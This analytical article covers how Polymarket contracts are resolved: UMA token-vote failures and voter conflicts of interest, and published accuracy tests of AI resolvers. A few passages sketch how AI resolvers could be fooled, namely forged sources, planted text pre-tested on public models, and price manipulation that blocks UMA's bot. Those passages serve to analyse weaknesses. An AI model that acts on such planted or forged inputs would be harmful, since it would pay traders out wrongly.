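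If an AI resolver dealt with the easy cases, people could spend enough time on the hard ones. Those people could also be better qualified, because a platform can afford to hire retired judges or subject experts for ten careful rulings a week, but not for ten thousand. The model could give them the sources it found and its reasoning.

Kota's trigger for human review is disagreement or low confidence among several models. This works when the evidence is unclear, but it fails against a forgery good enough to fool every model, because the case never reaches a person. A safer trigger is an objection from anybody willing to post a bond, regardless of the models' answers. Reviewers would also have to avoid deferring to the model's draft, especially if agreeing with it is quicker.

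AI-first resolution still needs someone to hear appeals. If UMA token holders decide them by vote, the system inherits the faults of UMA votes on the contracts where those faults matter most. Ben Fielding, Gensyn's chief executive, wants AI settlement instead, and called stake-weighted human voting "ineffective" during a dispute in June 2026, according to Cross in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. But the appeals process Gensyn has sketched also ends in a token vote.

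### The Ukraine minerals market

The best-known failure of a token vote came in March 2025. Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's proposed minerals deal before April, with about $7 million in trading, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. The two countries had not reached an agreement. (They signed one on 30 April, too late for the contract.)

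A trader called 50-Pence admitted proposing Yes anyway but denied cheating. He argued that the US Treasury Secretary had announced on television a deal for the next day, and that the deal's later collapse did not undo the announcement. A person with direct knowledge of the matter told DL News (*Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore*) that the proposer deliberately chose a weekend, when fewer people would be watching. A pseudonymous investigator found that the wallet behind the proposal had $200,000 on Yes, and another trader in the market alleged that the wallet was 50-Pence's.

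Another bettor disputed the proposal, and the argument moved to UMA's Discord server. DL News was told that people flooded the evidence thread there with posts urging voters to choose Yes. Polymarket's last-minute clarification in favour of No had little effect, and Yes won with 99% of the vote.

Polymarket conceded that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification, but it refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure". It called the situation unprecedented and promised to work with UMA to prevent another. But Devor describes a different contract on which Polymarket said that UMA "got this resolution wrong" and refunded traders. Whether losing traders were compensated therefore depended on Polymarket's discretion.

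Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, defended the voting system. He told DL News that voters "expect that they are walking into a den of snakes" and that the rules encourage them to vote their own beliefs. He said voters are suspicious of people with large positions in ambiguous markets. He also said his team knew of no bettors approaching token holders directly, but DL News saw chat logs in which a token holder said that prominent bettors often did.

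#### Could one holder have forced the result?

Much of the coverage blamed a single "whale", or very large holder. Crypto news outlets, citing a security researcher's post, reported that one holder had voted with 5 million tokens through three accounts, about 25% of the votes.

If 5 million tokens were 25% of the vote, about 20 million were voted in total. This holder could have met UMA's 5-million-token minimum alone, but not its requirement that 65% of staked tokens agree. That would have taken at least 13 million or so tokens, and more if some stakers abstained. The holder therefore needed at least 8 million or so from other voters, more than half of the votes they cast.

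Yes got far more than that, with 99% of the vote, or about 19.8 million tokens. Other voters supplied 14.8 million of those, so if the whale had switched sides, Yes would still have had 74% of the votes cast. That would have been enough unless more than about 12% of staked tokens had not been voted.

The 25% share could not have forced the ruling, and on these figures Yes would have won without it. This makes the episode look worse for token voting. A cap on votes could limit one dishonest large holder, but here nearly everyone else also voted for an agreement that did not exist. Perhaps they believed the posts, or they expected the others to vote Yes and did not want to pay a penalty for voting differently. A large holder can encourage that expectation by announcing its vote early.

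### What a false ruling would cost now

The deposit meant to deter attackers has shrunk. According to Devor, UMA traded at about 51 cents in May 2026, down 98% from its 2021 peak, and all the tokens together were worth roughly $46 million.

Suppose 20 million tokens are staked, as the minerals vote suggests, and an outsider wants 65% of the total. The outsider has to buy and stake *x* tokens such that

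*x*/(20 million + *x*) = 0.65,

which gives *x* of about 37 million. At 51 cents each they would cost $19 million. In practice they would cost much more, because 37 million is around two-fifths of all the tokens in circulation and buying them would drive up the price. An outside takeover is therefore still a serious expense.

People who already own tokens don't need to buy any, so they can lose only what their tokens are worth. A group with half of those 20 million staked tokens would lose at most about $5 million, even if a scandal made UMA worthless. Disputed contracts can be bigger than that. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket contract on peace between the United States and Iran went to a token vote (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Figures like this usually measure trading volume, which counts a share again each time it changes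 hands, so the payout at stake is smaller. But a group that controls the vote can also bet on several disputed contracts at once.

Voters can now also gain votes without owning the tokens. Cross reports that UMA.rocks, a pool that votes with other people's tokens, was advertising a 21% annual return to holders who delegated to it. The holders still own the tokens and take the loss if the price collapses. Whoever directs the pool gets the votes without that risk, so voting power no longer depends on having a deposit at stake. In April 2026, Domer described UMA.rocks as the largest voter in the system and a group of Polymarket traders with positions in the markets they judge.

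The claim that few contracts need a vote also looks weaker when measured by trading volume. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports Bloomberg's finding that votes settled 230 contracts in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in combined trading volume, or over $4 million per contract. Some reposts misstate the total as $10 billion. Bloomberg also counted nearly 2,000 such contracts over a year. If those were 0.21% of the total, Polymarket had roughly 900,000 contracts, and its $33 billion of trading in 2025 would average roughly $37,000 per contract. The periods don't match exactly, but the contracts that reach a vote are much larger than average.

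### Judges with money on the case

Three news organisations examined UMA's voters in May 2026, all using public blockchain data.

The Wall Street Journal matched voters' wallets to Polymarket accounts. It linked at least 60% of active voters to an account, and the true share could be higher, since a careful person can use separate wallets for voting and betting. That figure is weak evidence of conflicts of interest by itself, because a voter can have an account without betting on the disputed contract. But the Journal also found more than 300 disputes, about one in five, in which at least one voter had an open position on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast over half the votes.

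Barron's took a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA had settled over four months and used an AI coding tool to query the records. In 36 of the contracts (72%), at least one voter had a live bet, and all of those voters sided with their own bets.

The gap between Barron's 72% and the other newsroom's one in five is too large for a small sample to explain. Even allowing for sampling error, the true figure for the period Barron's covered would be between about 58% and 84%. Barron's looked only at recent months, when traders may have done more of the voting, and the two newsrooms may have matched wallets differently. I would not treat either number as the rate of corrupted rulings.

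A trader who honestly believes that Yes is correct will buy Yes and vote Yes. But an honest voter should sometimes find that the evidence has gone against an earlier bet, and Barron's found no voter who voted against their own bet. Some voters may have sold their losing shares before voting, which would remove them from the count.

Polymarket told Devor that UMA's penalties give voters "strong financial disincentives" to vote against a verifiable outcome, regardless of their other holdings. The penalties look too small to do that. At the 2023 rate of 0.1%, a voter with 100,000 tokens, worth $51,000, loses $51 for a wrong vote. If the same voter has $50,000 at stake in the contract and a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote, voting in favor of the bet is worth an expected $500.

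Lambur gave Barron's a better answer when he said that the conflicted votes were too few to change any result. That may be true, but conflicted voters can also influence other voters by arguing on Discord and announcing their choices.

### Why the largest voters never lose

Bloomberg found that nine wallets cast roughly half of the tokens used to vote in Polymarket disputes over three years. (Gensyn credits this finding to the Wall Street Journal.) The nine "essentially always voted together and for the winning position", according to a passage that Cross quotes.

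The winning record follows almost automatically from the voting rules, so it is weak evidence of great skill or great power. A side needs 65% of staked tokens to win. If a bloc holds more than 35% and votes together, the other side cannot reach that threshold, and the worst outcome for the bloc is a deadlock. Nine wallets with half the votes could together pick a side at random in every dispute and never lose. To win, they would need support from only 30% of the remaining tokens.

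They may vote together simply because they are accurate. Many disputes have a clear answer, and nine competent people who look it up will agree. DL News found that the winning side had at least 95% of the vote in 26 of 30 recent disputes, as one would expect if most of them were easy.

Herding would produce the same pattern. Let *p* be the chance that Yes wins and *k* the penalty for being on the losing side. Voting No costs *kp* on average and voting Yes costs *k*(1 − *p*), so a voter who cares only about the penalty votes Yes whenever *p* is above one half. The right answer matters to this voter only if it affects how other people vote. DL News saw a conversation in which a token holder admitted voting against the answer they thought was right.

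The third possibility is control. One person may own several of the wallets, so nine wallets could belong to fewer than nine people, or the owners may agree on answers in advance.

The minerals market is evidence that accuracy isn't the whole explanation. If the nine wallets voted in that dispute and sided with the winners as usual, they were all wrong. Two disputes from 2026 suggest that voters also follow Polymarket. In March, a voter with about 10% of the votes announced a Yes vote on whether Trump had talked to Xi Jinping that month, and the price of Yes rose to 96.5 cents without any fresh news. Polymarket then said that credible reporting did not support Yes. Dozens of voters switched, according to Devor, and the contract settled as No.

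In June, voters had to decide whether MicroStrategy had sold Bitcoin by 31 May. The company disclosed on 1 June that it had, but Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power went to No. One trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that the voters had no choice because Polymarket had written the answer into the rules.

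Polymarket's late advice in the minerals case failed, while its notes in these two cases worked. Timing plausibly explains the difference, because a voter who fears being in the minority needs to see the advice and expect that others have seen it. Distinguishing herding from control would require evidence beyond vote totals, such as who owns the wallets and what the owners said to each other before voting.

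### Reform since the minerals vote

Polymarket's international platform still sends disputes to UMA. The August 2025 whitelist of proposers makes opportunistic weekend proposals harder but does not change the vote. Polymarket and Risk Labs also confirmed in 2025 that they planned to improve or replace the process with help from Eigen Labs. Eigen Labs founder Sreeram Kannan told Bloomberg in 2026 that the work was paused because Polymarket was concentrating on expansion. UMA.rocks removed one voter, Scout, over allegations of market manipulation, but this did not change the rules.

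In a larger change, Polymarket now runs a second exchange without UMA. This US platform is centralised and regulated by the CFTC, and the company has hired former Justice Department and FBI officials to police it, according to ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). Polymarket has thus adopted something close to Kalshi's model for American customers, but most of its trading is still on the international platform.

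Hyperliquid, a crypto trading network, took the opposite approach in May 2026. The Defiant reports that its outcome contracts settle when the operators of the network's computers run automated newsfeed software, with no token vote or dispute window. That removes the voters Domer complains about, but also any chance to object if the software misreads the news.

Courts may force further changes. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for establishing the truth is open to manipulation. Traders who lost money on the Iran contract have also threatened to sue (Ynetnews, *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*).

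### Where the views part

Supporters of AI resolvers and of human judges can both cite high accuracy figures, but often for different contracts. A model's score across all settled questions includes thousands of sports results, while UMA's voters vote only on contracts that have been disputed twice. A fair comparison would give both the same disputed contracts and check their decisions against an independent answer.

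When a contract is loosely worded, human judges can consider what it was meant to cover. But that discretion can also make traders lose a bet they had won on a literal reading, as happened in the MicroStrategy market. Hall and Gensyn would rather fix the text and the model in advance, even if the result is sometimes silly.

Human judges have an advantage when somebody tampers with a source, because they can phone the weather office or ask why one thermometer disagrees with those nearby. They can do this only if the rules let them look beyond the named source. Their advantage is smaller against planted text, which can also target people, as the posts in UMA's Discord server did. But an attacker can test planted text on a public model beforehand, which is harder to do with a crowd.

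The deepest disagreement is over control. Supporters of using exchange staff as judges want a known company in charge so that somebody can punish it for cheating. Supporters of token votes and fixed models want nobody in charge. The voting records show that this is hard to achieve, since nine wallets hold much of the voting power and Polymarket's notes appear to sway many of the other voters.

Each arrangement also leaves different evidence for an investigator. Reporters used blockchain records to match votes to bets within weeks, but could not learn from them why people voted as they did. An exchange's emails might reveal motives, though usually only a regulator or a court would see them. If an AI resolver decided the outcome, an investigator can run the same model again, as long as somebody saved the pages it read.

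## How accurate AI resolvers are

AI resolvers rarely get a sports result wrong. They do much worse on politics, company news and anything that requires counting. Their overall scores in published tests range from 71% to about 95%, but they are hard to compare because the tests used different contracts, evidence and marking methods. Most testers counted a ruling as correct if it matched the platform's own, so the answer key included any mistakes the platform had made.

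### Easy and hard contracts

Chainlink built its resolver on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each of the 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, the software rewrote the question with explicit dates, collected full web pages through a search service, and reasoned from them to an answer. It matched Polymarket's ruling 89.3% of the time and did not match it on about 178 outcomes. Chainlink doesn't mention limiting the pages by date, so some may have reported how the contract settled.

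Kota tested models on 1,189 Yes/No questions from Kalshi contracts that closed in or after May 2025. A search engine supplied up to ten sources for each question, none published more than a day after the contract's resolution date. Three language models read the same sources and voted, with each vote weighted by the model's stated confidence. The weighted vote was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 59% for a program that always answered No.

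In June 2025, UMA reported results from a test of its bot on more than 3,000 live markets (UMA, 2025). The bot sends sports and price questions to a program that writes code to query a data provider, and open-ended questions to the search engine Perplexity. At the time, the bot posted its answers on the social network X and did not propose them on the blockchain, so no payout depended on them.

| Type of contract | Chainlink | Kota, weighted vote | UMA's bot |
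|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | 92.9% | 99.3% (includes asset prices) |
| Politics | 84.3% | 79.4% | not given |
| Crypto | 85.0% | 66.1% | not given separately |
| Companies | not given | 58.0% | not given |
| What somebody will say | not given | 80.8% | 72% (ignores "too early" cases) |
| All contracts | 89.3% | 83.4% | 78% |

The crypto results suggest that access to the right data can matter more than reasoning. Kota's models had to find a coin's price at a given moment through general web search, which tends to return commentary, forecasts and prices from nearby dates. UMA's bot got prices directly from an exchange and was almost always right. Polymarket already settles many price contracts with a data feed, so a language model adds little there.

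Contracts on what somebody will say are also hard to resolve, because journalists seldom publish counts of how often somebody said something, so the answer may not appear in any article. To determine how often Donald Trump said "steel mill" at a rally, UMA's bot had to find the right video, get a transcript and count the words, and the transcripts were often poor. Chainlink's resolver had similar trouble with a question on whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in a month.

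#### What the UMA bot's score means

Kota gives two accuracies for UMA's bot, about 90% in one place and about 78% in another. Both figures are in the June post, which gives "upwards of 90%" in its summary and 78% for all markets further down. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) repeats the 78% and gives about 95% when early or ambiguous cases are excluded. It also reports about 60% for an earlier prototype. The 78% is the better guide to how the bot would do as a resolver, because a resolver also has to decide whether a contract is ready to settle.

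Most of the bot's errors would probably have delayed a payout instead of sending it to the wrong people. In a second post, from July, UMA (2025) explained that the bot runs only after a person has proposed an answer, and people usually propose at the right time, so most of its "too early" answers were probably wrong. If all of them were wrong, and the 95% covers the markets on which the bot chose Yes or No, then the share *c* of markets on which it chose satisfies 0.95*c* = 0.78, which makes *c* about 82%. The bot would then have waited needlessly on about 18% of markets and picked the wrong side on about 4%.

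Even that score depends partly on the traders, because the bot rejects its own answer if Polymarket's price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome. This catches many errors, but it also means the bot isn't neutral. A trader who could hold the price of a false outcome at 85 cents or more could stop the bot from giving the true one.

People seem to do better, though nobody has measured by how much. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on crypto and AI, compares Chainlink's 89.3% with an accuracy of 98.2% for human answers in UMA's system. But UMA describes the 98.2% as the share of proposals that nobody disputed, so a false answer would count as a success if nobody disputed it.

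### Disputed contracts

Before using an AI model to decide appeals, a platform needs to know how the model handles disputed contracts. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) searched the records of 140,582 Polymarket events and found 259 that had been disputed and had since settled. They gave five models web access and Polymarket's rules, told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, and asked each model to rule three times. They counted the majority answer as the model's ruling.

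| Model | Agreed with UMA's final ruling | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The top three models are four contracts apart, which is too little to rank them. GPT-4o's answers matched the official ruling on 78% of these contracts, compared with 89% in Chainlink's test. The two teams used different search methods and prompts, but a drop of that size is consistent with disputed contracts being harder.

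Running a model again does not remove its disagreements with UMA. Qwen Max's answers differed from UMA's on 28 contracts but varied between runs on only 10 contracts in all, so at least 18 of the disagreements were the same in all three runs.

#### Agreement is not accuracy

Wen and colleagues measured how often the models agreed with UMA, which can be wrong. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* counts the Ukraine minerals ruling among UMA's failures. On that contract, this kind of test would penalize a model for correctly ruling No and reward one that had learned to predict the voters.

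DeepSeek's answers matched UMA's rulings 89.6% of the time, but its true accuracy depends on how it answered when UMA was wrong. If 5% of UMA's rulings on disputed contracts were wrong, DeepSeek's accuracy would be 84.6% if it matched all of those wrong rulings and 94.6% if it matched none of them. The agreement rate alone cannot show which figure is closer. Someone would have to check the disagreements by hand, which would also show whether a model can improve on the voters.

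The models may also have seen the answer. The only safeguard that Wen and colleagues describe is the instruction in the prompt, which can't stop a search engine from returning an article from the following week that reports how the contract settled. For older contracts, the result might have been in a model's training data. Kota's method is safer because the search tool filtered out later pages.

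Information from before the decision can also reveal the result. During a vote, news articles quote the odds and traders post guesses about which side is winning. A model that always picked the favourite would agree with UMA most of the time without weighing any evidence about the event.

Some of the 259 contracts may have been easy to settle. Wen and colleagues describe a typical history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. Under Polymarket's procedure, a single dispute only restarts the process, so a contract with that history may never have gone to a vote. UMA says that more than 80% of disputes are about timing. If someone proposed an outcome too early, the contract can be as easy to settle as any other once the deadline has passed.

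Wen and colleagues also don't report how many of the contracts ended in No. If about 70% did, a program that always answered No would have done about as well as GPT-4o Search Preview.

#### Predicting which contracts people will dispute

If a model could predict which contracts would be disputed, a platform could reword them or keep them away from an AI resolver. Wen and colleagues tested four models on 549 disputed contracts and 549 undisputed ones. They gave the models each contract's rules and dates, along with twelve worked examples, and asked whether a dispute would follow. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57%, DeepSeek 54%, Qwen Max 47% and GPT-4o 40%.

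Even Claude missed about two-thirds of the disputes. GPT-4o's score of 40% on 1,098 contracts is too low to be due to chance. Its answers tracked something in the wording, but in the wrong direction, so reversing them would have scored 60%, which is higher than Claude's score.

Wen and colleagues conclude that wording plays no decisive role and that disputes arise mainly from events, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation. The work in Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, suggests otherwise, since its program picked the disputed contract out of a pair about three times in four. The two scores measure slightly different things, but the difference in methods could also explain the gap. The Free Systems program learned from past disputes which flaws mattered, whereas Wen and colleagues showed the models a dozen examples and then asked for a verdict. Wording probably does help predict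 disputes, but a model needs training to use it.

### Why a vote among models adds little

One way to reduce mistakes is to ask several models and take the majority answer. In Kota's test, the three models scored 82.3%, 82.4% and 81.2% alone. A simple majority vote scored 82.9%, and a confidence-weighted vote scored 83.4%. The weighted vote got 12 more of the 1,189 questions right than the best single model, but it needed three times as many model calls. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the significance tests in the thesis compare the group methods only with each other.

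(One of the three models is uncertain. Kota's description of the method names GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, but the results credit the same slot to GPT-4o. The other two are DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B.)

If the models made mistakes independently, voting would help a great deal. Suppose each is right 82% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

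0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.551 + 0.363 = 0.914.

If the models' errors were independent, the vote would score about 91%. The actual vote scored much lower because the models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. For pairs of Kota's models, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Llama was wrong on 19% of all questions, but on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong.

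These correlated errors do the most harm when all three models are wrong, because no vote can then recover the right answer. If each model erred independently on 18% of the questions, all three would be wrong on about 7 of the 1,189 (0.18³). Kota reports that the models agreed on 978 questions and were right on 88.34% of them, so all three were wrong on 114. They split two to one on the other 211, where the majority was right on 57.82% and wrong on 89 questions. The majority vote was therefore wrong on 203 questions, and all three models were wrong on 56% of those.

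#### How the models fail together

Kota sorts the errors into five types but does not count how many belong to each. One type is retrieval failure, in which the search misses the fact that settles the contract. One contract asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it. They listed other hosts, so all three models ruled No and cited his absence from the lists.

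Models also make mistakes about time. Another contract depended on whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of the year. The index did, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly rejected the forecasts as evidence of what happened, but then treated the lack of a later report as proof that the index had never reached that level.

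A third type of error is hallucination, in which a model invents something that is not in the sources or the rules. In one case, three models had to rule on whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. The correct ruling was Yes, but all three ruled No. One treated the contract as being about a performer called Star, and the other two did not find the word, although their source articles covered the lyrics at length.

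Kota uses the term "shared bias" for cases where the evidence is available but every model misjudges it in the same way. One contract paid Yes if the first budget reconciliation bill to become law cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. According to the sources, the House version would cut about $625 billion and the Senate version over $200 billion more than that. All three models concluded that the total would probably pass $800 billion, but they still ruled No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

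In all four examples, the models ruled No when the correct answer was Yes, usually because the evidence was incomplete. Four examples are too few to establish a general bias towards No. If there is one, traders would discover it quickly, and a Yes share would be worth less than the probability of the event. The test may have contributed to the errors by making the models choose Yes or No. Kota suggests letting them answer that the evidence is insufficient, as UMA's bot can.

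#### Debate

Kota's fifth type, persuasive error propagation, arises when models debate. In a second version of the test, each model gave an answer, read the other two models' reasoning and could then change its answer. Accuracy was about 76%, lower than any of the models achieved alone. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading the others to abandon correct answers. The model labelled GPT-4o, for example, switched from right to wrong 26 times and from wrong to right 16 times.

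Kota's numbers do not support persuasion as the main cause of the debate system's lower score. The debate system got 81 fewer questions right than the majority vote, but the models changed their answers only 88 times in the whole test, 45 times for the worse and 43 times for the better, for a net loss of two individual answers.

Almost all of the loss in accuracy occurred before the debate began. When the models agreed in the first round, they were right only 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% in the voting test. Undoing the later changes that the model labelled GPT-4o made to its answers puts its first-round score, before it had read anything from the other models, at about 75%, compared with 82% when it worked alone.

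A difference in the prompts may explain the lower accuracy. The thesis describes the debate's first round as identical to the voting test, but the prompts in its appendix differ. The debate prompt instructed the models to rule "based only on the evidence provided", while the voting prompt left out "only". That word could have made the models even more reluctant to infer a Yes from incomplete sources. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, small changes in wording lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points, which would matter a great deal under Hall's proposal, where whoever creates a contract also writes the prompt.

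### Which rulings to send to people

Kota's more useful result concerns how well agreement and confidence identify the rulings that can skip human review. Kota separated high from low confidence at the median, an average stated confidence of 0.91.

| Models' answers | Questions | Majority correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
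| Split two to one | 211 | 57.8% | 89 |
| Total | 1,189 | 82.9% | 203 |

Confidence helps predict accuracy only when the models agree. When they disagreed, the majority was right 56.5% of the time if average confidence was high and 58.2% if it was low.

Based on the table, a platform has two main options. It could automatically settle only the confident, unanimous cases, which would cover 47% of the questions, let 12 errors through and leave people to rule on the other 626. Or it could automatically settle every unanimous case, which would leave people only the 211 split questions but let 114 errors through. If people made no mistakes, the first policy would be right on 99.0% of all questions and the second on 90.4%.

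The first policy would take three times as much human work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert settled questions by hand with AI assistance, taking 13 minutes each on average. At that rate, people would spend about 136 hours on the 626 questions under the first policy and 46 hours on the 211 under the second. Either policy would be a big change for Polymarket, where users dispute only 1% or 2% of proposals.

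Even at the 2.1% error rate in the best row of the table, about 210 of every 10,000 automatically settled contracts would pay out wrongly. Kota chose the confidence threshold and measured its accuracy on the same questions, so accuracy might be lower on new contracts. A bonded challenge period, like the one UMA already runs, could catch some of the remaining errors.

### Newer models

All the models in these tests are out of date, so their scores probably understate what a resolver built in December 2026 could do on ordinary contracts. The newest models in a published test of resolution appear to be Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Bosse and colleagues used in January 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models.

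Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, on subjects such as court cases, sanctions and central banks. Three Gemini agents then searched the web and ruled on each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided the ones they disagreed on. An expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand, so the answer key did not depend on a vote or a platform.

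The system made errors on 4 of those 100 questions. It resolved one Yes question as No and one No question as Yes, and it ruled on two questions that it should have cancelled because the required data did not exist. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

That is much better than the 17% in Kota's test, but newer models are only one possible reason. These agents could search for themselves instead of relying on ten sources from a single query. The questions were also unusually clear and easy to check. The system drafted 14,073 and kept about a tenth, after other AI agents removed any that looked ambiguous or that an AI agent might be unable to resolve. A platform could apply the same filter before listing a contract, but it would have to reject many contracts that people want to bet on.

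Bosse and colleagues found that the choice of model made a large difference. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road safety grants on its website between two dates. Gemini based its ruling on the current page's "last updated" date, which fell inside that period. Claude either recognised that the current page couldn't settle the question or, with a different prompt, found archived copies from the right dates. Gemini also tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

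Some questions remained hard because the answer was behind a search form. When asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, the Gemini agents found no news of it and wrongly concluded that it had not happened. That inference is reasonable for a major event such as an American attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported, but additions to a sanctions list may get no news coverage.

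#### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis has a related measure of what late-2026 models do when they don't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall with 3,000 open-ended questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or an admission that it did not know.

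AI models differ greatly in how often they give a false answer to questions they can't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon does so 4% of the time and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting.

Astra's 51% was still a large improvement on its predecessor's 92%. Artificial Analysis removed some of the easier questions in October, so the September figures may not be exactly comparable with those for Google's models.

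A resolver reads sources instead of answering from memory, so these rates do not measure how often it would rule wrongly. They matter most when the search finds nothing, as in the Glen Powell case. The resolver should then wait or refer the question to a person. Anyone choosing a model should therefore include "can't tell" as an option in the prompt and test how often the model gives that answer when it lacks evidence.

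#### No test included an adversary

Nobody tried to fool the models in any of these tests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* sets manipulation aside when it discusses accuracy, and Kota leaves it to future work. UMA's bot was tested on live markets, but no payouts depended on its answers, so traders had no reason to deceive it. Some of the older contracts may have attracted misleading posts, as the minerals market did, but their writers were trying to sway human voters. Kota's three models all read the same sources, so one good forgery could have fooled all three.

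## Disputes in which the contract's wording has no single right answer

An accuracy score assumes that every contract has a correct answer. In several of Polymarket's largest disputes, people who had seen the same evidence still disagreed about which side had won.

People disagreed about these contracts for different reasons. Sometimes nobody could establish the fact that the outcome depended on. Sometimes everybody knew what had happened but read a word such as "suit" differently. Sometimes the rules were clear, but following them seemed to defeat the point of the bet. An AI resolver can do little about a missing fact. It can apply a vague word or a literal rule, but somebody still has to decide how to read it.

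### When nobody can establish the fact

By early March 2026, traders had bet more than $115 million on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as supreme leader of Iran by 28 February. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that attempts to settle the contract stalled because traders disagreed about the timeline of the attack that killed him, and so about when he died.

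A language model that reads the same conflicting reports as the traders has no better evidence about the time of death, so it can either wait for more or guess. The rules could set a default in advance for cases where the time stays uncertain, for example that No wins unless an official statement dates the death before the deadline. The market could then pay out without establishing when the person died, but applying the default wouldn't require a model, since a clerk could do it as easily.

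In the market on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the winner was disputed and the contract's rule was unclear. The official result and credible reporting pointed to different winners. a16z crypto quotes complaints that the dispute process was "severely rigged" and acted as "judge, jury, and executioner".

The official result shows whom the government declared the winner, but independent reporting is better evidence of who got more votes. If a locked prompt had ranked the two sources, traders would have known which of those questions they were betting on. If the prompt had listed both without ranking them, the model would have had to choose between them, and traders would have learned its choice by running the model themselves or when they lost their bets.

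### The Zelensky suit market

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has avoided formal suits since Russia's 2022 invasion and wears military-style clothes to show solidarity with soldiers and civilians (Peaster, *Polymarket's Suit Saga*, 2025). On 22 May 2025, a Polymarket contract opened on whether he would wear a suit before July (404 Media, *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*). It would pay Yes if a photograph or video showed him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June (Protos, *Polymarket suitgate*, 2025). The resolution source was "a consensus of credible reporting" (The Defiant, *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket*, 2025).

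On 24 June, Zelensky wore a black jacket, a collared shirt and trousers, without a tie, to a NATO summit in The Hague. The BBC called the outfit a black suit, and a community-run Polymarket account posted that he had been "in a suit last night". DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* found that most outlets covering the event also called it a suit.

Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA community, argued that voters' own views on whether the outfit was a suit were irrelevant because, under the rules, the outcome depended on what the media believed. Traders on the No side replied that the jacket was too stylised to count as a suit. They also had a precedent, because UMA had ruled that a similar outfit Zelensky wore in May wasn't a suit.

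UMA's voters considered the June contract three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results:

| Date of dispute | Too early | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 92.74% | 7.26% | not given |
| 30 June | 93.76% | 6.00% | 0.24% |
| 4 July | 1.30% | 5.44% | 93.25% |

The contract could pay Yes as soon as Zelensky wore a suit, so voters who chose "too early" on 25 June had decided that his NATO outfit was not a suit, but he still had time to wear one. Once the deadline had passed, the same judgment meant voting No. The contract settled as No on 8 July.

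No vote on the contract went to Yes, although some accounts say it first resolved that way. a16z crypto reports that UMA's token holders reversed an initial Yes resolution, and The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* dates the supposed Yes ruling to 1 July. They probably mistook a proposed answer for a ruling, since Wen and colleagues note that people proposed and disputed both Yes and No. This mistake makes it look as if voters took back a payout that traders had already won.

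#### Trading after the photographs

Trading volume was just over $14 million when DL News first covered the dispute in late June. 404 Media reported more than $160 million a few hours before the final ruling, and The Defiant puts the final total at $242 million. Other outlets reported between $200 million and $240 million, probably because they rounded or counted earlier.

If those counts are comparable, about 94% of the trading took place after the outfit was public. According to The Defiant, more than 57% of all the trading, or about $138 million, took place in the last six days, after the contract's window had closed. Those traders were forecasting how UMA would classify an outfit Zelensky had already worn.

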